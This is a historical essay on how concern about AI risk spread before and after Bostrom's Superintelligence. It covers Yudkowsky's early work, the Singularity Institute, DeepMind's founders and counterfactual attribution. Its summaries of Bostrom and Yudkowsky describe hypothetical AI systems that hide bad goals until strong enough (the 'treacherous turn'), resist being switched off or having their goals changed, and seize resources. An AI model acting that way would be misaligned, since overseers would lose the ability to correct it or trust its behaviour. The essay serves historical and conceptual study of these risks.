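# How concern about AI risk spread in 2014–2016 without the book Superintelligence

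## The book, the years 2014–2016 and the question of what would have happened anyway

*Superintelligence* (2014) is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University. It is about AI risk, which here means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The term does not cover other harms from AI, such as lost jobs and autonomous weapons. Only a few small institutes worked on AI risk when the book came out, but within two years newspapers, AI laboratories and charitable foundations were discussing it.

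Several other things also drew attention to AI risk. The physicist Stephen Hawking signed an article on the danger, the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned of it repeatedly, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell made the case to others in his field. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Judging the book's effect therefore requires an estimate of how much attention AI risk would have received without it.

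Oxford University Press published the hardback in Britain on 3 July 2014. Americans could buy the Kindle edition by 1 August, according to *MIRI's August 2014 newsletter* by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Superintelligence released in United States* (2014) announced the American release on 3 September. An American who spoke up about AI risk in August 2014 might therefore have read the Kindle edition, while one who spoke up in May had at most seen a draft or heard Bostrom talk.

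### What Bostrom argued

Because people have cleverer brains than other animals, the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom worries that a superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond humans in nearly all fields, could have similar power over people. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, sets out how Bostrom thinks one might arise. Bostrom considers several routes, including emulating a human brain in software and enhancing people genetically, and finds AI the most plausible. He treats the speed at which a system gains intelligence as the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). At first human engineers supply the effort. Past a crossover point the system does most of the work itself, so each gain adds to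 the effort behind the next one. Unless the difficulty rises as fast, the system could pull far ahead of people and of every rival project. Bostrom thinks a fast rise is likely enough to plan for, though he does not rule out a slow one.

Bostrom gives two theses to explain why superintelligence would be dangerous. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not care about anything people care about. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. His stock example, which he repeated in the September 2014 interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, is a superintelligent agent built to maximise the number of paperclips. Even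 without malice, it would have a reason to eliminate people, since they might switch it off, and a use for the atoms in their bodies.

Bostrom also argues that good behaviour in tests would not prove a system safe. In a passage that also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak system with the wrong goals may do best by cooperating until it is strong enough to stop. Its makers therefore have to solve the control problem, which is how to make sure a superintelligence acts as they would wish, before they build one. Bostrom opens the book with a fable on this point, which his publisher reprinted as *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*. A flock goes looking for an owl egg to raise as a helper, while a few sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, afraid that the others will return before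 they succeed. Bostrom did not say when superintelligence would arrive, but the median answer in a survey he had helped run gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century.

Brundage collects some doubts about the argument. The economist Robin Hanson thought innovation was too widely spread for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds it up, which casts doubt on the link between effort and progress. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might stop machines at about the same point where it stops people.

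Much of the argument was also older than the book. Steve Omohundro had described the convergent goals in 2008, and Bostrom had used the paperclip example in 2003. By April 2014, Muehlhauser and Bostrom had published the core of the argument in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, which describes a machine that tries to solve a mathematical problem and takes the resources people depend on to do it. Brundage describes the earlier literature as mostly conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, and thinks Bostrom's book is markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive. Without *Superintelligence*, the argument would still have existed, but it would have lacked its fullest statement and the standing that a university press lends.

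### Timeline, 2000–2016

Most of these dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI |
| June 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 2003 | Bostrom publishes the paperclip example |
| 2005 | FHI opens at Oxford |
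| November 2006 | Robin Hanson starts the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky also writes |
| 2008 | Omohundro publishes "The Basic AI Drives"; the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* includes a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky starts the website LessWrong |
| February 2009 | A panel of the AAAI, a society of AI researchers, meets to discuss the long-term future of AI |
| December 2009 | The third edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook cites Yudkowsky |
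| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
| June 2011 | Legg discusses AI risk in an interview on LessWrong |
| July 2013 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) launches in Cambridge |
| October 2013 | James Barrat publishes *Our Final Invention* |
| 26 January 2014 | Google announces its purchase of DeepMind and sets up an AI ethics board |
| April–May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek publish an op-ed on AI |
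| May 2014 | The Future of Life Institute (FLI) holds its launch event at MIT |
| June 2014 | Musk voices worry about AI on the television channel CNBC |
| 3 July 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears in Britain |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends the book on Twitter |
| September 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears in the United States |
| October 2014 | Musk calls AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" |
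| November 2014 | Russell writes on AI risk for the website Edge |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that AI could end the human race |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI holds a conference in Puerto Rico; an open letter on AI research priorities appears the same month |
| January 2015 | Musk gives FLI $10 million |
| January 2015 | Tim Urban publishes two long posts on superhuman AI on the blog Wait But Why |
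| 28 January 2015 | Bill Gates states his concern on Reddit |
| 25 February 2015 | Sam Altman, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, blogs about the threat |
| July 2015 | FLI announces its first research grants |
| August 2015 | The funder Open Philanthropy publishes a report on AI risk and adds $1.2 million to FLI's grants |
| 11 December 2015 | Musk, Altman and others announce OpenAI |
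| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol by four games to one |
| 6 May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority for the year |
| June 2016 | Researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| August 2016 | Russell opens the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley |
| September–November 2016 | The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputes Bostrom's case in *MIT Technology Review*; Russell and Allan Dafoe reply |
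| 12 October 2016 | The White House publishes a report on the future of AI |

### Earlier, larger or different

The table's entries become more frequent after July 2014, when *Superintelligence* was published. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for the national assessment of British research, attributes changes in public understanding, policy and philanthropic funding to the book, which sold 250,000 copies, and to related work at FHI. Universities write these case studies to earn credit for their research, so we should expect a generous reading. Bostrom was more careful in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Andy Fitch. He said that one aim of the book was to bring attention to the risk, and that he regarded this aim as achieved. This describes how much attention the risk was getting, and other people may have helped to bring that about.

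A fair estimate of the book's effect compares what happened with a counterfactual baseline, which is how attention would have changed if Oxford University Press had not published the book in 2014. People who evaluate public spending routinely make this comparison. *Additionality Guide* (English Partnerships, 2008), a manual for judging regeneration projects, gives an example in which employment in an area rises from 8,000 jobs to 20,000 over ten years with a project, but would have reached 15,000 without it. The project therefore added 5,000 jobs, although a before-and-after comparison gives 12,000. If employment would otherwise have fallen to 5,000, the same project would have added 15,000 jobs, and the before-and-after figure would have been too low. Attention to AI risk looks more like the rising case, since Google's ethics board and the Hawking op-ed both came before the book.

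The baseline removes only the book. Bostrom still has his institute, papers, lectures and friends. Other work could also have taken the book's place. An editor who ran a review of *Superintelligence* in August 2014 might otherwise have run a piece on Musk or on Barrat's book, so a count of articles that mention Bostrom overstates what he added. English Partnerships calls this effect displacement and subtracts it.

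The manual also distinguishes between projects that make activity happen sooner, on a larger scale, at a higher quality or among a particular group. Scottish Enterprise's *Appraisal and evaluation guidance* (2024) summarises such differences as "bigger, better and/or faster". A book may have three separate effects on attention, making it come earlier, grow larger or take a different form, as when people who would have worried about robot armies worry instead about a machine with a badly chosen goal. Among the critics above, Grace disputed Bostrom's crossover point in his own terms, which shows what a change of form can look like.

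Lead time measures the first of these effects as the number of months by which attention reached a given level sooner than it would have on the baseline. If a country's newspapers reached twenty articles a month on AI risk in January 2015, and would otherwise have reached that level in September, the lead time is eight months. At forty articles a month it might be two months or twenty, so a lead time means little unless the level is given.

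While attention is still growing, it is hard to tell whether the book increased it or only brought it forward. Suppose attention grows by 10% a month both with and without the book, and the book puts it six months ahead. At any given date, attention is then 1.1⁶, or about 1.77, times its baseline level. Someone comparing the two on that date would conclude that the book had raised attention by 77%, even though the baseline would reach the same level six months later. The difference shows only when growth slows. If both curves flatten at the same level, the book only brought attention forward, whereas a gap that remains after they flatten is a lasting effect.

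### When several causes would each have been enough

Suppose a town council will repair a bridge if either an engineer reports that it is unsafe or the local paper campaigns for the repair. The engineer reports in March, the paper starts its campaign in May, and the council repairs the bridge. The repair would have gone ahead in March without the campaign and in May without the report, but it would not have happened if both had been missing. This is overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce a result, so it still happens if one is removed. Together the report and the campaign were decisive, and the report by itself brought the repair forward by two months. Someone who asks about each separately, "would the repair have happened without it?", gets a yes both times and might conclude that neither mattered.

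Now suppose the editor began her campaign because she had read the engineer's report. Without the report, she would not have campaigned and the bridge would have stayed broken. The campaign depended on the report, so it could not have served as a backup cause.

A channel is any person, text, organisation or event through which concern about AI risk reached new people. Every channel's independence is open to doubt, in three senses. A channel is independent of the book if it would have operated had the book never appeared. It can also be independent of Bostrom's other work and contacts, which go back to the 1990s. Finally, it can be independent of the other channels, so that it counts as a separate cause rather than another appearance by the same few people.

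The Hawking op-ed dates from 2014–2016, but the published book did not prompt it. *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014) reached readers of the *Independent* on 1 May, and the blogger Eugene Wei had already quoted the text on 22 April in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The book came out on 3 July, so the article still appears on the baseline.

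But the signatories complain in the op-ed that little serious research on the subject goes on outside non-profit institutes, of which they name CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. Bostrom's own institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), promptly pointed out that the article cited its work. Three of the four signatories, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, sat on CSER's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted on the Cambridge philosophy faculty's website. Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had not yet held its launch event, dated to May in its *Our history*, when the text began to circulate. So the op-ed was independent of the book, but not of Bostrom's circle or of the other channels. It is unclear how much weight these ties deserve, since naming an institute shows only that the signatories knew of it, and the four eminent scientists might have written much the same article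 had FHI never existed.

Independence from the book matters most for the main question of what the book did. The other two kinds of independence determine how robust the baseline is. If Musk's warnings, the op-ed and the Puerto Rico conference all depended on the same handful of people, they were closer to one cause than three, and a single failure could have undone the baseline. After July 2014, dates alone can't show whether an event was independent of the book. Bostrom's American tour that September, as advertised by the Future of Humanity Institute (2014), included an event with FLI and a student group at Harvard, followed by stops at Microsoft's research laboratory, Google's headquarters and MIRI. From then on, the other channels were also spreading the book's ideas, and only evidence about particular people can separate its influence from theirs.

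### Four audiences

Mainstream attention to AI risk means attention from outside the small groups already working on it. It came from four audiences: the general press, AI researchers, technology leaders and funders. They started with different views of AI risk and listened to different people, so the book could have mattered a great deal to one and hardly at all to another.

The press had several reasons to write about AI risk. A journalist interviewed Bostrom in August 2014 for the article Noema carries as *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, and the introduction mentioned Google's purchase of DeepMind, the ethics board and a tweet by Musk from the same month. Without the book, that interview probably would not have happened, but the press would still have had the other news to report.

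AI researchers seem to have become concerned about AI risk later. Relatively few of them were thinking about AI safety before the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*. The institute organised the conference and had reason to stress its effect. But if its account is roughly right, *Superintelligence* had not persuaded many AI researchers in the six months after it was published.

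GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes how the staff behind Open Philanthropy came to the subject. They already knew the arguments but were puzzled that mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with them. When they heard about the coming conference, they paused their inquiry, apart from keeping up with major new material such as Bostrom's book. This fits poorly with a simple story in which the book persuaded these funders, though the book may have influenced them through the researchers whose opinion they were waiting for.

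There are so few technology leaders that a single reader can change the result for the whole group, and an average over them is not very informative. The measures also differ. One can count newspaper articles month by month and estimate how much earlier coverage reached any given level with the book than without it. A foundation either opens a programme or does not, so the book's whole effect there may be to change the date of one decision.

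## Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the Singularity Institute, 2000–2014

More than ten years before Bostrom's book came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, was warning that a badly designed superintelligence could kill everyone. He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he founded with two others in 2000 and which became MIRI in 2013. None of this work depended on *Superintelligence*, so it is part of the baseline. How much it would have achieved without the book depends a good deal on whom it had reached by July 2014.

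### From hastening superintelligence to fearing it

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online companion to the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, Yudkowsky writes that he initially spent several years hoping to create AI as quickly as possible. He told the story at length in a series of 2008 essays, now hosted on the website Read the Sequences. According to one of them, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, until 2000 he wanted any superintelligence as soon as possible and proposed trying every approach at once in a kind of open-source Manhattan Project.

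He reconstructs his argument for this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so we can ignore that possibility when we compare actions. If life has a meaning, people have failed to agree on what it is, and we need a superintelligence to find out. If p is the probability that life has a meaning, and U(a) is the value of an action a if it does, the expected value of the action is p × U(a) + (1 − p) × 0. The second term is the same for every action, so only the first affects the choice.

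The algebra works, but zero is the wrong value to use. Even if no moral truth binds every possible mind, people still prefer some outcomes to others, and being alive to being dead. Yudkowsky later decided that he had confused a logic that would compel any mind with what people mean by "right". If no such logic exists, a superintelligence has no reason to discover what people mean by "right" and act on it.

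Yudkowsky says in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his doubts began in 2000, when it occurred to him that people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would presumably want that, and Yudkowsky did not want him to regret his help. So he began working out how a programmer might write a fallback morality into a machine. For a while he saw this as insurance against an unlikely problem, and he still meant to start building an AI as soon as the institute could afford it.

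The bigger change came from a science fiction story that he never finished. As he describes in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, the plot involved a mindless physical effect that forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Natural selection and human intelligence also do this, and he started to think of all three as "optimization processes". An AI would be another. Its designer could give it any utility function, meaning any rule for scoring outcomes, and it would steer the world towards whatever scored highest. He concluded that the system he had proposed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled the space within its reach with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. In late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he accepted that he did not know how to build a safe AI and should stop trying to start building one.

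These dates may be wrong. Yudkowsky admits that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. But texts from the time support the outline of his account. The archive of the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, shows that he sent the list a draft on "Friendly AI" in 2001. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), discusses how to design a machine whose actions would be benevolent. So he was treating an AI's values as a design problem by 2001, even if he gave up his own plans to build one only later.

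### The argument he then made

The institute's short statement of the case is *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). It starts from the claim that intelligence does not bring good values with it. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that an AI with harmful goals would normally try to keep them, even as it became more intelligent. They compare it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. An AI's makers therefore have to choose its goals well at the start, since a conscience added later would conflict with what the system already wants.

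On this view, most goals would lead to harm because an AI could use the resources that people need, which is the reason Bostrom later gave. Yudkowsky made the point in his chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which is also on his website. The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". A programmer could not avoid the problem by listing a few good aims, because human values are too complicated and people cannot identify them by introspection. Even an accurate list might become outdated. Yudkowsky and colleagues point out that a machine with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky had proposed having the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and could think for longer.

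Yudkowsky used a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, as an example of what not to do. Hibbard had suggested training a superintelligence to value human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard thought this absurd, arguing that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any person and would not mistake a tiny picture for a happy human. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular kind of neural network.

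In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky quotes Hibbard's objection and defends the example. A set of training pictures fits many different rules, and the machine may not learn the one its makers had in mind. Hibbard is surely right that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, but the dispute is over whether it would care about the difference, and his point about accuracy does not settle that.

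In the last part of their argument, Yudkowsky and colleagues described a machine that keeps improving itself, as Bostrom later did. They accepted that diminishing returns might slow it down, but still expected its intelligence to rise quickly, partly because enough spare hardware might exist by then to run many copies of the program, and partly because humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could have built a civilisation. If the rise took less time than people need to develop safeguards, nobody could learn from a first failure. They also wrote that an unsafe system might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, an idea that Bostrom's book called the "treacherous turn" four years later.

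Robin Hanson contested Yudkowsky's claim about how fast machines would improve in a long online debate with him in late 2008, later published as a book under both their names. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this claim more than on its other parts. If machines improved slowly, people could discover that they had given a machine the wrong goals and try again, and the complexity of human values would be more an engineering nuisance than a threat to the species.

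### Mailing lists, blogs and summits

Yudkowsky's first readers already enjoyed thinking about the distant future. They were the Extropians, followed by visitors to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, which published Yudkowsky's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?*, in May 2001. The blog Overcoming Bias and then LessWrong brought him a different audience. Many of his essays there were about how to reason well, and readers who came for those also found his essays about AI.

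Some of these readers were trying to build AGI, a system able to do nearly any intellectual task a person can do. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) has comments on LessWrong from Ben Goertzel, who ran an AGI project, and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later and owed part of his interest in AI risk to Yudkowsky. Legg thought the plan of solving Friendliness first was itself risky. He wrote that without a concrete design to work on, Yudkowsky would probably miss important things, and someone else would build a powerful AGI before he had finished. Yudkowsky answered that safety had to be part of an AI's design, not a separate module, and he refused to hurry out of fear of rivals. Legg evidently understood the problem but disagreed about what to do, which fits his later decision to start an AGI company.

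The Singularity Summits, which the institute held from 2006, brought such people together. The singularity is a common name for the point at which machines far surpass human intelligence. Steve Omohundro presented an early version of his argument about convergent goals at the 2007 summit in San Francisco, a year before he published "The Basic AI Drives". Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of the internet phone service Skype, said in May 2011 that he thought the summits valuable as a place to discuss and spread the ideas. He was talking to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors. Their edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), is among the best records of how the ideas spread this way before the book.

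### Tallinn persuaded, Karnofsky unmoved

Tallinn told Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and that this was by far its most important contribution. By then Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at more than 10%. He compared the work to looking for a cure for one's own terminal illness, where it makes little sense to ask for commercial by-products. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), funded other groups working on such dangers, and invested in DeepMind, where he became a director. CSER opened a year before *Superintelligence* came out, and FLI held its launch event two months before, so the book cannot have influenced Tallinn's conversion or much of what followed from it.

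Karnofsky was harder to persuade. He asked why anyone would need to build a machine that acts on the world. One could instead build something like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to you. A system of this kind would predict the results of different actions and report them, and people would then decide. Tallinn thought about it for a day and replied with three cases:

- The system is too weak to predict what changes to its own code would do. Then it is not much more capable than its makers, and no sudden rise has taken place.
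- It can predict this, and it makes the changes. That is the self-improving machine Yudkowsky feared.
- It can predict this but leaves its code alone. Then the situation is unstable, because anyone could attach a simple program that keeps asking for the best way to reach some goal and carries out the answers.

Karnofsky agreed that the third system would be enormously dangerous. But he was more worried that a person would use it to seize power, and he thought research on Friendliness would be of little use against that danger. Tallinn largely conceded this, but said such research might still make it more likely that someone built a safe AI first. Karnofsky also struggled to judge the institute's staff, who had few of the technical credentials or achievements he expected.

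Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the call and had a more basic doubt. He suspected that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were such vague ideas that they might not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the situation to defusing a bomb, and Amodei thought that if the ideas didn't apply, trying to defuse it could set it off.

Karnofsky later helped to set up Open Philanthropy, which made AI risk a major priority in 2016, and Amodei was the first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that year. In this conversation, three years before *Superintelligence*, both had heard the institute's case from a well-informed supporter and had not accepted it. So they did not need Bostrom to tell them about AI risk, but something after 2011 changed their minds.

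### Thiel's money for DeepMind

The summits also helped to get DeepMind started. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes how Yudkowsky introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel at the 2010 summit. Thiel then invested $2.25 million. The founders were looking for money and Thiel was interested in AGI, so they might have met there without Yudkowsky's help, but the summit was still the institute's event.

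Yudkowsky seems to have helped direct Thiel's money to an AGI company whose founders worried about AI risk, but it is doubtful that he persuaded Thiel to worry about it. Thiel had funded Yudkowsky's work, but investing in an AGI company doesn't prove that he feared AGI. His later views suggest that any fear he had did not last. Gizmodo reported a lecture in which Thiel described the Antichrist of our century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave the example of "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

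### What Altman's tribute is worth

On 3 February 2023 Altman, by then chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot reproduced the tweet in *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted With Panicked AI Researcher?* (2023).

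Altman was not a neutral witness. Yudkowsky had been saying in public that companies like OpenAI were going to get everyone killed, and telling him that he had helped to bring them about was an effective reply whether or not it was accurate. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, mentions that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize, but Altman's thanks were at least partly a taunt, because they were for speeding up what Yudkowsky most wants to stop.

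The tweet's claim about OpenAI also deserves more trust than its claim about DeepMind. Altman was not a founder or early funder of DeepMind, so he was presumably repeating what others had told him. Hagey's account agrees with his, but she was writing his biography and may have relied on some of the same people. Altman did have first-hand knowledge of OpenAI as one of its founders, though he did not say how Yudkowsky had been critical to its founding. In December 2022 Yudkowsky had written that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met, so any influence on Altman before OpenAI's founding in 2015 must have come through Yudkowsky's writing or through other people.

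Altman was also talking about interest in AGI, which is different from concern about AI risk. Someone could read Yudkowsky, decide that superintelligence was possible, and hurry to build it. The tweet is decent evidence that some of OpenAI's founders knew Yudkowsky's ideas, but poor evidence that the company would not exist without him. It also doesn't show how many of the founders shared his fears before they read Bostrom.

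### Who was listening by July 2014

In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues described the institute as "too small to carry out all the needed research", and hoped to get other people started on it through fellowships, summits and papers. A year later Tallinn counted only two to five research groups anywhere that took safety seriously, depending on the definition.

Journalists who noticed Yudkowsky could find him hard to take seriously. The science writer John Horgan interviewed him for the video site Bloggingheads.tv in 2008, and admits it did not go well. In his introduction to a later interview on *Scientific American*'s website, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan called Yudkowsky's beliefs preposterous and compared them with a leading geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan is only one journalist, and a sceptical one,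 but an editor in 2013 would still have been taking a bigger risk with Yudkowsky than with an Oxford professor who had written a book for a university press.

Some academics took notice of Yudkowsky. The standard AI textbook cited him in its third edition, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers published a paper on the intelligence explosion, then wrote a reply to the many responses it drew. Another philosopher, Colin Allen, responded to Yudkowsky's paper on Friendly AI in an academic collection. Allen picked out what Yudkowsky calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a superintelligence will bake an enormous cheesecake because it could, when it would also need a motive to do so. Yudkowsky used this point against confident predictions of both paradise and doom, and philosophers can discuss it without accepting his forecasts.

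AI researchers were harder to persuade. From 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong reader, emailed experts questions about AI risk and published the replies. He asked when they expected machines to match people at science and programming, and how likely such a machine was to rewrite itself to a vastly superhuman level within hours, days or five years. He also asked how likely a self-modifying AI was to cause human extinction within a century. LessWrong's index of the series lists 36 people, including the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Legg, who answered in 2011.

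The series also introduced experts to Yudkowsky's scenario, since anyone who replied had to think about it for at least a few minutes. But it shows how little contact his community had with AI researchers. Kruel told his experts that he had no academic post and wrote for no publication, and that he wanted to estimate "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". A community in regular contact with the field would hardly have needed to ask. The list of respondents also leaves out everyone who ignored his email and includes several people already working on AGI, so it probably overstates how willing the average researcher was to discuss the subject.

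Yudkowsky's language was part of the difficulty. In 2016 he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice, but found that the rest of the first step had too much jargon for him to tell whether he agreed. A machine learning professor without Caplan's goodwill or interest in the subject would have had less reason to persist.

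Some AI developers were exceptions. Tallinn told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had urged colleagues at an Oxford conference to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". But Tallinn added that the developers he had talked to did not necessarily know about the problem.

So it is largely true that Yudkowsky persuaded a few influential people and had little direct effect on the press or on academics. His indirect effect on the press was larger. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book for general readers, drew on interviews with him. The Hawking op-ed named four institutes in the spring of 2014. Yudkowsky had co-founded one of them, MIRI, and Tallinn had co-founded two, CSER and FLI. Newspaper readers who had never heard of either man were already learning about AI risk through organisations the two had helped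 to create.

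## DeepMind's founders and their own fears

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had worried about AI risk for more than ten years when Bostrom's book came out. Unlike most people in Yudkowsky's circle, he had a doctorate in AI and helped run a company that was trying to build AGI. The founders sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, five months before the book was published, and one condition of the sale led to headlines about human extinction.

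### From Yudkowsky's talk to *Machine super intelligence*

In 2000 Yudkowsky gave a talk at the start-up where Legg worked as a software engineer under the AGI developer Ben Goertzel. Around 2001 Legg read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that growth in one makes the other more valuable, so he expected researchers to look for algorithms that could exploit both, and to find them. He thought that during the 2020s they would be able to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and concluded that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

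Kurzweil gave Legg a date, but he was mostly looking forward to such machines, so Legg's worry probably owed more to Yudkowsky.

Legg took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university. He began a doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2003, according to a profile in TIME. Most of his thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is mathematics. It concerns AIXI, an ideal agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but the theory helped Legg to define intelligence. On his definition an agent π has the score

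Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth, so an agent gains far more from doing well in simple environments. The lengths depend on which machine runs the programs, and the theory doesn't specify one, as Legg admitted to Patel.

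A machine with a high score would be good at getting whatever its reward measured, in almost any setting. The formula doesn't measure whether people would want the machine to pursue that reward. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and Legg had the mathematics for it six years before *Superintelligence*. At the end of his own thesis, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster. The Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave him a $10,000 prize.

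### The Halloween scenario

Legg was a researcher at University College London when he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, in 2009. They founded DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist who had known Hassabis since childhood. In *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, Sebastian Mallaby (2026) includes a 2009 lecture by Legg in his account of how the other two founders came to share Legg's concern about AI risk.

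That may or may not have been the talk Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London on 31 October 2009. The talk's listing on the events site Upcoming ended with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. David Wood (2009) wrote up the answer from Legg's forty-third and last slide in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep neural networks and understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. He expected that many groups would then be building AGI modeled on the brain, and that the most promising would get time on supercomputers about a thousand times faster than a desktop. A program that was almost at human level on a desktop might become superintelligent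 on a supercomputer, with unpredictable results. Legg expected that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make an AI friendly by then.

In Legg's scenario, the sudden jump comes from people moving a program to a bigger computer. The program doesn't have to rewrite itself, as it does in the scenario Yudkowsky stressed. Hanson's doubts about self-improvement therefore weaken Legg's scenario less, though it still fails if a thousand times more computing power brings only a modest gain in ability.

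Wood thought it would be very hard to shift research towards safety because so many groups were working independently in different countries. Legg published his own plan on his blog the same year. He thought the Singularity Institute was betting on one centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system, and he expected that bet to fail. He preferred something like a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once one team began to succeed, the priority would become making its design as safe as possible. DeepMind, which started with Peter Thiel's money, was a single company, but it was based on the same idea that people who fear AGI should help to build it.

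### "Number 1 risk for this century"

Legg gave his fullest public statement in 2011, when he answered questions that Alexander Kruel was emailing to experts. Kruel asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

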